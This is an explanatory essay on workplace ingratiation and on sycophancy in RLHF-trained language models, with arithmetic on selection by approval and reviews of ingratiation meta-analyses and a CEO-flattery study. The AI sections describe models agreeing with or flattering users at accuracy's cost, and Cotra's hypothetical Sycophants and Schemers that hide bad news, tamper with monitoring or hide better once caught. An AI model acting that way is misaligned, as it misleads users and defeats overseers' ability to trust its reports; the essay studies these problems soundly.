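Reading a store's leaflet is very different from writing an annual appraisal. The students had no continuing relationship with the store, and they were not going to judge anybody's work. A rating form also invites the kind of deliberate thought that led the students to correct for flattery. But evaluators fill in the form months after most of the conversations that shaped their opinions. If their first reaction lasts better than their reasons for distrusting it, as the students' seems to have done over three days, the delay will help the flatterer.

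The same result casts doubt on one piece of evidence about directors who admire a high-status colleague before meeting him. According to the University of Michigan account, the colleagues' high ratings of these directors' likeability show that the colleagues never sensed insincerity. But Chan and Sengupta's students warmed to the store even though they knew what it was doing, so the colleagues could have sensed insincerity and still liked the directors.

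### Flattery that does not look like flattery

Skilled flatterers can also avoid raising suspicion. Stern and Westphal interviewed 42 directors of large American companies to find out which tactics people are least likely to interpret as manipulative. One was to phrase flattery as a request for advice. Instead of telling the director that he was right to start early, the engineer asks how he knew to. The question contains the same compliment, but it also lets him believe she is talking to him because she wants to learn.

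Another was to argue before agreeing. The engineer objects to the early start, lets the director answer, and says that he has convinced her. Her agreement then seems earned, whereas agreement from someone who always agrees tells him little, as the arithmetic of the dilemma shows. If she never believed the objection, the director is worse off than if she had simply agreed, because he now thinks that somebody has tested his decision.

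Stern and Westphal found that managers who flattered subtly were more likely to obtain board seats. Mays, in *Corporate Sweet Talk*, describes the finding as showing that flattery brings an appointment only if its target does not recognize that the flatterer wants a favour. The managers who used subtle tactics most had often worked in politics, law or sales, or came from the upper class. The result partly supports the sceptics, since it implies that chief executives reject flattery when they see the motive. But it has the same weakness as the other boardroom studies in this line of research. Good managers may also be pleasant company, so their ability, rather than their flattery, could explain the board seats.

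In *CEOs use these stealthy tactics to exert their influence*, the organizational psychologist Adam Grant aptly compares people who develop subtler tactics to a virus that mutates after a medicine has neutralized it. When an evaluator punishes clumsy compliments, the clumsy flatterers stop or leave, and the flattery he still hears is the kind he doesn't recognize, so he may honestly but wrongly report that he can always spot it.

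### What better detection would change

Suppose the director learned to recognize every attempt to win his favour. Excessive praise, praise just before a request, and most of what an awkward subordinate says to please him would stop working. Supervisors already penalize these, so the gain would be modest. He would gain more from spotting the advice request and the staged argument, which depend on his not seeing the motive. But honest employees also ask for advice and concede arguments, and if he learned to distrust both, some of them would stop asking questions or admitting that he had persuaded them.

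Other forms of ingratiation would still work on an evaluator who spots deception, because they don't depend on deceiving him. A compliment he knows is false may still warm him a little to the person who gave it. A chief executive who recommends a manager because she defers to him has understood her correctly, but the shareholders lose. Selective reports would also work, since the engineer's account of the two good trials is true and the evaluator cannot infer the third from her manner.

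Detecting the agreement that Prendergast described would also not correct it, because the director could know exactly why the engineer wrote 5 months and still be unable to work out that her trials had shown 10.

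## The view that any learner selected by approval will learn to please, AI included

In every explanation so far, the subordinate has a motive, whether to be liked, to earn a bonus or to avoid a scene. The most general explanation needs no motive, so it can apply to a computer program as well as to an engineer.

### Selection without a flatterer

The argument has three premises:

1. An evaluator's approval depends on the quality of the work and also on things about it that merely please him.
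2. The work he sees varies in both respects.
3. The process keeps, rewards or repeats the work he approves of most.

Selection acts on the total of quality and pleasingness, so both will tend to increase. The argument does not depend on the learner having intentions or self-interest.

Suppose the director asks for 100 project proposals and picks the one he likes best. His approval of each is

approval = quality + 0.5 × pleasingness

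where quality and pleasingness are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of approval is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and its standard deviation is about 1.12. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning proposal has about 2.8 points more approval than an ordinary one. Each extra point of approval goes with an average of 1/1.25 = 0.8 points of quality and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 points of pleasingness. The winner therefore gains about 2.2 points in quality and 1.1 in pleasingness.

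The director has done well, since choosing by quality alone would have gained him only 2.5. But the winning proposal also suits his opinions unusually well. This can happen even if all 100 authors wrote exactly what they thought, because some of them happened to share his views. If he tells everyone to write like the winner and repeats the exercise next year, pleasingness will rise again.

The conclusion depends on how merit and pleasingness are correlated. If the proposals that pleased the director were usually bad, with a correlation below -0.5, choosing by approval would lower pleasingness, because their faults would reduce approval more than their charm increased it.

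### When quality becomes hard to improve

Choosing from more proposals does not by itself change the ratio of quality gained to pleasingness gained. The best of 10,000 still gains two points of quality for every point of pleasingness. The ratio changes when quality becomes harder to improve but pleasingness does not.

Say the engineer is revising a proposal. Her first hour on the substance adds 1 point of quality, and each further hour adds half as much as the one before. Each point of quality is worth 1 point of approval. An hour spent adapting the proposal to the director's tastes always adds 0.4 points of pleasingness, which is worth 0.2 points of approval. A third hour on substance adds 0.25 points of approval, but a fourth would add only 0.125, so to maximize approval she should spend every hour after the third on his tastes. After ten hours the proposal is no better than it was after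 three, but it has 2.8 more points of pleasingness. Someone who tried changes at random and kept whichever the director liked most would end up with much the same proposal.

Heavy selection can also favour a kind of work that the evaluator usually marks down. Suppose half the proposals contradict the director and half agree with him. Approval scores for those that contradict him have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those that agree have a mean of -0.5, because he finds most agreement clumsy, but a standard deviation of 1.5, because he loves agreement that is done well. If he picks the better of two proposals, one that agrees with him wins about 45 percent of the time. If he picks the best of 100, one that agrees wins about 77 percent of the time, because most of the very high scores belong to that group.

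### Training a language model on human comparisons

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers to instructions. Many add a stage based on human preferences. The best-known method for this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps and trains the model to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly.

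A rater first sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects him. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that this may happen because agreement seems more supportive or because the rater shares the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the rater also wrote the question. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants in one study consistently rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy.

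Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and in the most common version the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If raters pick the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 62 times in 100, the scores that fit their choices differ by about 0.5, whatever their reasons for choosing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that if users are mostly right, raters will favour agreement for good reasons, but the training may still teach a general link between agreement and reward.

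In the last step, developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(strength × score), where strength is how hard the training optimizes for the score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that when users state something false, the original model agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects them 70 percent of the time. The table shows how often it agrees after training.

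| Strength of optimization | If agreement scores 0.5 higher | If correction scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |

The same training can therefore make a model more or less agreeable, depending on what raters liked. If the original model never agreed with a false statement, the training would have nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues prove that under light optimization, a trait becomes more common if it goes with higher scores among the answers the model already gives. Under heavy optimization, a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse this effect, as the best of the 100 proposals did.

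They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. If 35 questions in 100 were like the middle column of the table and 65 like the right-hand one, the model at strength 4 would agree in about 30 percent of its answers overall, the same as before training. But the agreement would now be concentrated on the questions where agreeing scores higher, and a test that measured only the overall rate would miss the change.

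### What AI researchers mean by sycophancy

AI researchers call the outcome sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, in which a model matches the user's beliefs rather than the truth. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and called the concept fragmented. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Ye and colleagues distinguish between affirming what a user thinks and affirming the user as a person, and between open and implied affirmation. The experts mostly agreed that unwarranted praise counts as sycophancy.

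An answer can be sycophantic without containing a false statement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the answer shifts toward agreement, and as a result the model fails to exercise independent judgement or make a needed correction. The last condition matters because a user's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) notes that a model may have good reason to change its answer when a user disagrees. The engineer in Prendergast's model likewise had good reason to move from 10 months to 9, and only the further move to 5 was conformity.

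These definitions leave out the motive that defines ingratiation. Under them, a chatbot's praise is sycophantic if the user's work did not deserve it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that the word "sycophancy" implies a motive, since sycophants in ancient Athens were people who made false accusations for personal gain. They prefer terms such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that do not measure how people perceive the answers.

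### The comparison with employees

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) compared training a powerful AI model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company the child has inherited. The child can judge the candidates only by tests the child makes up. Some candidates are Saints, who want to help. Some are Sycophants, who do whatever will please the child in the short term. Others are Schemers, who behave well only until they have the job and can pursue their own plans.

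The child's tests tend to let Sycophants through. If he picks the plan that sounds best, he may get a bad plan that a skilled talker has explained well. If he picks the candidate whose decisions are most like his own, he gets a company run the way an eight-year-old would run it. Cotra argued that the people who train very capable models will be in the child's position, because they will judge behaviour that they only partly understand. Her example was a financial model that earns approval when its customers seem to make money, and so learns to put their savings into Ponzi schemes. More generally, she thought such models might learn to cover up bad news. If evaluators discovered this and withdrew their approval, that might only teach the model to hide things better.

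Cotra's Sycophant pursues approval as a goal, which the selection argument does not require. She reports that optimists doubt AI models will have goals in this sense and think her three characters make them too human. This objection does not refute the selection argument, since the winning proposal had no goal either, though it does limit what one can conclude. A model with a habit of agreeing with its users may mislead them, but the habit alone gives no reason to expect it to tamper with the cameras that monitor it, which is another of Cotra's worries.

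Optimists also hope that rewarding honest answers where people can check them will produce honest answers where they can't. That depends on which rule a system learns when more than one fits its training, as another of Cotra's examples shows. If every example of an invented object is red and has the same shape, a program that learns the colour scores as well as one that learns the shape, and in practice neural networks tend to learn the colour. Similarly, if agreeable answers have usually also been correct, training on approval rewards "agree with the user" and "be right" equally, and may produce either.

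Communication researchers have compared AI models directly with human flatterers. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, find excessive agreement, uncritical validation and suppressed dissent in both. They think people accept both because praise confirms a favourable view of themselves. The main difference they see is that human flattery is deliberate, while an AI system has no intentions and agrees because of its training data, training objectives and design. This contrast is probably a little too sharp, since Vonk found that human ingratiators are often unaware of what they are doing. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, liken one of three kinds of AI sycophancy to the strategic ingratiation that Jones described, and the other two to keeping the peace and avoiding conflict, but do not claim that people and models share the same mechanisms.

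### Reading the evaluator

A polite opening pleases almost everyone, but a learner can reliably agree with users only if it can tell what they think. Suppose half of all users favour a policy and half oppose it, and an answer gains 1 point of approval if it takes the user's side and loses 1 point if it takes the other. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart gains nothing on average by taking sides. One that predicts the user's side correctly 90 percent of the time gains an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. Training on approval therefore rewards any ability to work out what the user thinks.

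Balancing the questions between the two sides of a debate does not remove this reward. Shapira and colleagues note that raters are biased toward whatever the user believes, so the bias can favour opposite answers to the same question. Users often reveal their beliefs without stating them, for instance by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change.

Mood works in a similar way. A model that detects distress can offer comfort, and raters will usually be right to approve. But *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimized for users' well-being, warns that when raters reward affirmation, models can learn to treat emotional support and endorsement as the same thing. It cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming delusions that frightened their users, when they could have suggested ordinary explanations.

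In the 100-proposal example, knowing the director better would make the proposals vary more in how pleasing they are. If the standard deviation of pleasingness were 2 instead of 1, the winning proposal would gain about 3.5 points in pleasingness and 1.8 in quality. Knowing more about the evaluator seems to have a similar effect on AI models. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

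### How much pleasing, and whether it is deceit

The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. If the director gave pleasingness a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the winning proposal would gain 2.5 points in quality and only 0.25 in pleasingness. The size therefore depends largely on how much evaluators care about being pleased, which can only be determined from evidence about evaluators.

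In research at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human comparisons, using an AI model to grade how agreeable each answer was. In a collection made by the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9 percent, and tied in the rest, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Part of the preference was for agreement with users who were right.

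The collections differed most when users made unsound claims about morality or other people. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This may be because many Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, which put them in the position of the flattered director. The other raters were closer to onlookers, who are quicker to recognize flattery. This is only a guess, since the collections also differ in other ways.

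Sycophancy may also have sources other than approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in a question, but that models gave way to a user's objections mainly after later training. Approval may have had some influence before preference training, when developers chose which example answers to train on, but a model could also learn to defer by imitating people who do.

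The argument also does not show that the learner deceives anyone, since none of the 100 authors had to write anything they disbelieved. To show deception in a model, researchers would at least need evidence that it had the right answer and gave a different one to please the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) provides part of this evidence by counting only cases in which the model answers correctly when the question is neutral. That rules out ignorance, but the model may still have changed its answer because it treated the user's opinion as evidence.

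Reading the answers more closely may not reveal why a model agreed. Jain and colleagues prompted a model to agree out of warmth, for advantage or to avoid conflict. They could tell the three apart perfectly from activity inside the model, but a classifier that saw only the text was right 58 percent of the time. Likewise, the director can't tell from reading the winning proposal whether its author believed it.

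## How much ingratiation changes ratings and the evaluator's own judgement

Selection by approval favours ingratiation only to the extent that ingratiation raises evaluators' ratings. Researchers have tried for decades to measure how much it does so in people, mostly by correlating how much employees or job candidates ingratiate with the ratings they receive. Several meta-analyses have found that the correlation is positive on average, but they differ on its size.

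### What the pooled studies show

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on liking, as Jones's account predicts. The effects also depended on the tactic, how transparent it was, whether the ingratiator directed it at a superior, a subordinate or a peer, and whether the judge was the target or an onlooker.

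Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003), in *Influence tactics and work outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.23 between ingratiation and performance assessments of all kinds, or 0.35 after correcting for unreliable measurement. The uncorrected correlation was 0.17 for supervisors' ratings alone, 0.41 for interviewers' ratings, and only 0.09 for pay and promotion. Self-promotion, or talking up one's own work, correlated slightly negatively with supervisors' ratings.

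*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) studied the image that candidates project in job interviews and also found a large difference between interviews and jobs. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017), the latest of the four meta-analyses, separated tactics focused on the other person, such as flattery and agreement, from those focused on oneself, such as self-promotion. The table compares the results, with rho in brackets where I have a matching pair.

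| Meta-analysis and tactic | Interview ratings | Job performance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues, ingratiation | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Barrick and colleagues, impression management | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Peck and Levashina, other-focused tactics | 0.13 (0.17) | 0.23 (0.25) |
| Peck and Levashina, self-focused tactics | 0.17 (0.24) | 0.11 (0.18) |

The first two rows of the table fit Wayne and Ferris's idea that impression management matters most while an evaluator is still forming an opinion. The third row does not, because it suggests that flattery works better on supervisors than on interviewers. The effect also varies between interviews. *Interviewers' Sensitivity to Impression Management Tactics in Structured Interviews* found that interviewers in structured interviews gave impression management relatively little weight compared with job-related competencies.

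### Why the estimates disagree

The odd result in the third row seems to come from a single sample. Peck and Levashina's figure of 0.23 combines four samples with 4,113 people in total. They also report separate results for the three samples in which the person being flattered did the rating. Those three have 388 people in total and an average correlation of 0.15, so the fourth must have about 3,700 people and a correlation of about 0.24.

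Their list of included works contains the meta-analysis by Higgins and colleagues, which found 0.23. They probably entered that whole meta-analysis as if it were one very large study. If so, their own 0.23 repeats the earlier finding and does not confirm it. It also includes interviewers' ratings, because the earlier 0.23 covers assessments of all kinds. The figure for supervisors alone was 0.17.

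The result of a meta-analysis can depend heavily on how it weights its studies. The simplest approach, the fixed-effect method, assumes that every study estimates the same true correlation. It lets large samples dominate the average, which is sensible if that assumption holds. Peck and Levashina used a method that allows the true correlation to vary between settings, but it also weights studies by size, so one sample supplied nine-tenths of the average. If all four samples counted equally, the average would be about 0.17. Weighting by size also made the result look much more certain than it is. The 95 percent confidence interval runs only from 0.23 to 0.28, which is very narrow for four samples.

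The correction for unreliable measurement causes more disagreement. Higgins and colleagues' correction raised 0.23 to 0.35, while Peck and Levashina's raised it only to 0.25. Peck and Levashina mostly used coefficient alpha, which measures how closely the answers on one form agree. A supervisor who likes an employee may score her highly on every question, so alpha can be high even if no other supervisor would agree. A correction based on agreement between supervisors is much larger. For instance, if ratings have an interrater reliability of 0.52 and the measure of ingratiation has a reliability of 0.83, then 0.23 becomes 0.23 / √(0.52 × 0.83), or about 0.35.

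In the three small samples of flattery on the job, the correction raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.28, whereas for flattery in interviews it raised it only from 0.13 to 0.17. The uncorrected correlations are therefore about equal, and flattery's apparent advantage on the job comes from the correction and the one large sample.

The teams also counted different things as ingratiation. Peck and Levashina's other-focused tactics include flattery, agreement and favours, but also bargaining and appealing to a higher authority, which few people like. Pooling tactics that people like with ones they dislike will make flattery look weaker than it is. Peck and Levashina's job performance ratings include judgements of whether someone is ready for promotion, and a few of their interview ratings, such as whether a candidate expected an offer, don't measure the interviewer's judgement.

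The meta-analyses also disagree about whether effects are larger in the laboratory or in the field. Higgins and colleagues found a larger effect of ingratiation in the laboratory (0.33) than in the field (0.21). Barrick and colleagues found a slightly smaller effect of impression management on interview ratings in the laboratory (0.30) than in the field (0.36). Peck and Levashina expected real interviewers to resist impression management better, because they have to answer for the people they hire. Their data supported this for self-focused tactics, but flattery had slightly more effect in the field.

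One difference does fit the experimental findings on vanity. In Peck and Levashina's interview data, other-focused tactics correlated at 0.15 with ratings given by the interviewer they were aimed at, and at 0.08 with ratings given by an observer, though the second figure comes from only four samples. Peck and Levashina suggest that the interviewer is too busy asking questions and keeping the conversation going to separate charm from competence, which would explain the gap without vanity. Whichever explanation is right, an employer could have one person ask the questions and another do the scoring.

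### What a correlation of 0.17 amounts to

The figure of 0.17 is probably the most useful of these for a supervisor's rating of an employee. It is uncorrected, so it describes the rating that a flattered supervisor actually gives, and it excludes interviewers.

If ingratiation and ratings both follow a bell curve, the tenth of employees with the highest ratings will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean rating. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.17 puts them about 0.3 standard deviations above average in ingratiation. For interviewers' ratings, where the correlation is 0.41, the same calculation gives about 0.7.

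| | Pay and promotion (r = 0.09) | Supervisors' ratings (r = 0.17) | Interviewers' ratings (r = 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the outcome that goes with ingratiation | 1% | 3% | 17% |
| Average ingratiation of the top tenth, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Share of the top tenth who ingratiate more than average | 56% | 62% | 78% |

So if the engineer's company rewards the top tenth of its staff by rating, about 62 of every 100 people rewarded will be above-average ingratiators, compared with 50 if ingratiation and ratings were uncorrelated. Most of the difference between good and bad ratings has nothing to do with flattery, and a blunt employee who does excellent work will usually do well. Someone who puts a colleague's promotion down to flattery will usually be wrong, or at least missing most of the explanation.

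A small advantage can still add up over a career. If a company promotes the top tenth by rating three times, those who come through all three rounds will average about 0.9 standard deviations above the starting group in ingratiation, which is higher than over four in five of that group. This assumes that people's ingratiation stays the same and that their ratings are otherwise unrelated from one round to the next. If the correlation is 0.09, as Higgins and colleagues found for pay and promotion, the figure is about 0.5. Real ratings carry over from year to year because some people are consistently better at their jobs, which would shrink both figures. But senior managers could well be noticeably more ingratiating than the people they manage, even though ingratiation has little effect on any one year's ratings.

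### The spread behind the averages, and what causes it

The true correlation varies widely around an average of 0.17 or 0.23. Meta-analysts describe this variation with a credibility interval, which estimates the range of true correlations across settings after allowing for chance. (A confidence interval describes how precisely they know the average.) For flattery and similar tactics in interviews, Peck and Levashina found an average rho of 0.17, with an 80 percent credibility interval from -0.03 to 0.37. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, these tactics go with lower ratings in about one setting in seven. For self-promotion and similar tactics on the job, the interval ran from -0.17 to 0.52, so the correlation would be negative in about one setting in four.

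Much of this variation probably comes from who is flattering whom. If a sample mixes skilled flatterers, who gain by it, with clumsy ones, who lose, the average effect can be close to zero even though flattery strongly affects both groups. A correlation also measures only a straight-line trend. If relationships are best at a modest level of ingratiation, as Wang and colleagues found among newcomers in China, a company's correlation will depend on whether most of its staff are below or above that level.

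The larger problem is that most of the field studies measure ingratiation and ratings at about the same time, so they cannot show whether ingratiation raises ratings or employees are warmer toward bosses who already rate them highly. When the same person reports both the ingratiation and the rating, that person's mood or general opinion of the employee can inflate the correlation. Correcting for unreliability solves neither problem and makes the inflated correlation larger.

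Wayne and Liden collected ratings months later, which solved only part of the timing problem. The experiments that establish the direction of cause do not show how large the effect is in an office. The 0.17 figure is best read as a rough guess at how much flattery affects a supervisor's ratings. It could be too high if good employees are also pleasant, or too low if supervisors did not notice the most skilful flattery.

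### What flattery did to chief executives

Flattery may change the evaluator's opinion of himself as well as his rating of the flatterer. When an engineer tells her director that his decision to start early has paid off, she gives him a reason to trust his own judgement, and he may rely on it the next time a trial fails.

Park and colleagues tested this idea on chief executives, whom they expected to believe flattery for several reasons besides vanity. People tend to search their memories for past successes that confirm a compliment. Chief executives also regard other senior managers and directors as experts on strategy. And people are more inclined to believe something they have heard from several sources. But flatterers all exaggerate in the same direction, so praise from six of them is much less informative than six independent opinions.

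In January 2001 the researchers sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies, chosen at random from those with more than $100 million in sales, and 572 replied. The final sample of 451 excluded executives who left within three years and those for whom too few directors answered later questions. The researchers also surveyed people in a position to flatter these executives, mostly directors on boards where the executives served and senior managers at other companies, and 3,135 replied.

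These colleagues reported that in the past year they had each, on average, given the chief executive a slightly exaggerated compliment on his strategic insight 3.64 times and agreed with him on strategy without fully sharing his view 3.31 times. At that rate, a chief executive with six such colleagues would hear about 22 exaggerated compliments a year on strategy alone.

The chief executives' own counts of compliments closely matched the colleagues' counts (average kappa 0.84), as in Westphal and Stern's survey. Again, this does not show that the chief executives knew the compliments were exaggerated.

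To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked each chief executive to compare his strategic judgement and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". His colleagues answered the same questions about him, and his overconfidence score was the gap between his answer and their average. Chief executives generally rated themselves higher than their colleagues rated them.

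The researchers then measured how much each company changed its strategy over the next two years, using changes in how it divided its spending, how much it borrowed and how many markets it was in. They measured its performance relative to competitors two years after that, and asked outside directors whether any chief executive who had left did so voluntarily.

### From flattery to dismissal

Chief executives with more social status, from seats on prestigious boards, elite degrees and exclusive clubs, received more flattery, especially from lower-status colleagues. Those who received more flattery were more overconfident, and overconfident chief executives changed strategy less, particularly when their companies were doing badly. Companies that changed strategy less performed worse afterwards, and boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executives of poorly performing companies.

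Park and colleagues report a t-value and a standard error for each link in this chain, and multiplying the two gives the coefficient. The units are roughly standard deviations, except for strategic change, which has a standard deviation of about 1.5.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Flattery to overconfidence | 0.46 |
| Overconfidence to strategic change, at a company with average performance | -0.39 |
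| Additional effect of overconfidence for each unit by which performance is lower | -0.64 |
| Strategic change to later performance | 0.28 |
| Low later performance to dismissal | 0.72 |

At a company performing one unit worse than its competitors, a chief executive who receives one unit more flattery than average will be 0.46 units more overconfident. The company will change its strategy by about 0.46 × (0.39 + 0.64) = 0.47 units less, which is about a third of a standard deviation. Its later performance will be about 0.47 × 0.28 = 0.13 units lower, which matches the researchers' own estimate of the combined effect.

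Overconfidence matters most when a chief executive has a reason to reconsider his strategy. In the model, chief executives with average overconfidence change strategy slightly more when performance is poor, while those one unit above average change it less the worse their companies do. Park and colleagues suggest that the more overconfident executives blame the industry, the economy or the managers who carried the strategy out. A director who has heard all year that he has excellent judgement can react similarly to a failed trial by deciding that his staff ran it badly.

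At companies with low performance, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery of the chief executive eventually raised the likelihood of the executive's dismissal by 64 percent. If boards would otherwise have dismissed 5 of every 100 such chief executives, they would dismiss about 8. By coincidence, Westphal and Stern gave the same 64 percent figure for the effect of flattery on a manager's chance of a board seat. So flattery helped the managers but hurt some of the chief executives they flattered, although the harm took years to appear and no single compliment caused it.

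The researchers also asked chief executives and their colleagues how many times the colleagues had passed on negative information about the company's performance, its competitors and how it was carrying out its strategy. The number did not correlate significantly with flattery. This fits the view that flattery and silence are separate behaviours, and suggests that flattered chief executives hear as much bad news as other chief executives but are less inclined to blame their strategy for it. However, the count doesn't measure how bluntly colleagues put the information, so the engineer's "a point to watch" might have counted as a negative message.

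### How far to trust the chain

Park et al. tested many rival explanations. Colleagues did not privately think less of the chief executives they flattered most, so flattery was not simply a sign of a weak leader. High-status chief executives did not surround themselves with low-status people who were likely to flatter them. The results also held when the researchers controlled for narcissism, for the need for deference, and, among 313 chief executives who answered in two consecutive years, for earlier overconfidence. The check for earlier overconfidence matters most, because overconfident people may attract flattery or reward it.

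The link from flattery to overconfidence is probably weaker than the coefficient of 0.46 implies. The simple correlation between the two was 0.24, hardly higher than overconfidence's correlations with favourable press coverage (0.22), social status (0.19) and the company's past performance (0.18). In the published model, only flattery affects overconfidence directly. Chief executives with high status and good press also received more flattery, so the coefficient for flattery will include some of the effects of status and press coverage.

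Status could easily make people think too well of themselves even if nobody flatters them. Georgesen and Harris (1998), in *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?*, pooled studies of power and performance evaluation and found that as people's power increases, they evaluate themselves more favourably and others less favourably. Controlling for earlier overconfidence should remove much of this problem, but only if status had already had its full effect by the earlier year.

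The simple correlations also suggest that overconfidence alone does not explain the link between flattery and strategic change. Flattery correlated with change at -0.29, and overconfidence did at -0.26. If flattery discouraged change only by making chief executives overconfident, its correlation with change should be about 0.24 × -0.26, or -0.06, but the actual figure is almost five times as large. Flattery may discourage change in another way too, for example by persuading the chief executive that his colleagues support the strategy, whatever he thinks of his own ability. Or something the study did not measure may affect both. Companies with settled strategies and long-standing relationships might have more compliments and less change.

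The measure of change also records only how far a company altered its spending, borrowing and markets, and doesn't show whether those changes were wise. On average, companies that changed more did better later, but some chief executives who changed little were presumably right to do so.

The flattery in this study came mostly from people who did not work for the chief executive. Excluding his subordinates, who were a small part of the sample, did not change the results. A director hears most of his compliments from people whose pay he decides, and he may discount them more than he would a fellow director's. The study is therefore better evidence that praise from peers can distort a leader's view of himself than that the engineer's praise will distort the director's.

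## Whether people learn to ingratiate, and whether they know they are doing it

Even a small reward for flattery could fill an organization with flatterers over time. Suppose the managers in the engineer's company flatter the director more than new recruits do. They may have worked out that flattery works and decided to use it. They may also have picked up the habit without deciding to, because people tend to repeat whatever earns them a smile or a good rating, whether or not they notice the connection. Or the managers may not have changed, and the director may have promoted the recruits who already liked to please.

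### How to tell the explanations apart

Calculation, reinforcement and selection all predict that the managers will flatter more than the recruits, so a survey that finds this difference can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when conditions change.

| What changes | Calculation | Reinforcement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula replaces the director's ratings | Flattery drops at once | Flattery fades as it goes unrewarded | Individuals carry on as before |
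| The engineer gets a new boss who dislikes praise | She stops when she hears about him | She stops after several cold responses | She goes on praising him |
| A colleague flatters her way to promotion | Others who notice copy her | Only the colleague flatters more | Nobody flatters more, but a flatterer has moved up |

A company with records of individuals could measure selection fairly easily. Say its engineers average 3.0 on a five-point scale of ingratiation, and the ten it promotes averaged 3.4 beforehand. Two years later, those ten average 3.6 and the rest still average 3.0. Selection accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6-point difference, and the other 0.2 is a change in the people promoted.

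Calculation and reinforcement are harder to separate, because a reward also carries information. Thomas Ostrom showed this in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, an older experiment published online in 2013. An interviewer said "good" either when participants gave favourable answers on an issue or when they gave unfavourable ones. Participants thought the interviewer held the view he had rewarded, whatever they had heard about his opinions beforehand. An engineer who hears "good" after agreeing with her director gets a small reward and learns what he thinks, and either could be the reason she agrees with him again.

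### Experiments that varied dependence

Early experiments on ingratiation varied how much one person needed another's approval. In *Tactics of Ingratiation among Leaders and Subordinates in a Status Hierarchy*, Edward Jones, Kenneth Gergen and Robert Jones (1963) paired freshmen in a naval officer-training programme with older students who outranked them. The partners exchanged opinions and descriptions of themselves. The researchers told some pairs that it was important to get on well and asked others to be accurate. In *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*, Hamilton (1983) lists this emphasis on mutual attraction among the ways experimenters have varied dependence.

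When getting along mattered, the freshmen moved their stated opinions toward their partners' more than the older students did, mainly on naval matters. But the researchers could not assign rank at random, and a freshman might reasonably think an older student knew more about the navy. So some of this deference may have been learning from a better-informed person, like the engineer's sensible move from 10 months to 9.

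Hamilton reports that in 1965 Jones and other colleagues found that people ingratiated more when they were bad at a task or could not tell what the supervisor wanted, and when the supervisor seemed open to influence. In 1968 Kauffman and Steiner found more ingratiation toward superiors who had discretion over rewards, although several interactions and confounds complicate that result.

Gergen and Taylor (1969), in *Social Expectancy And Self-Presentation In A Status Hierarchy*, told some participants that their group's aim was productivity and others that it was solidarity. Low-status participants who knew nothing of their partner's expectations described themselves more favourably when the aim was productivity and more modestly when it was solidarity. High-status participants did not change how they described themselves. Once participants knew what a partner expected of them, most conformed,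 but high-status participants in the productivity groups did the opposite of what their partner expected.

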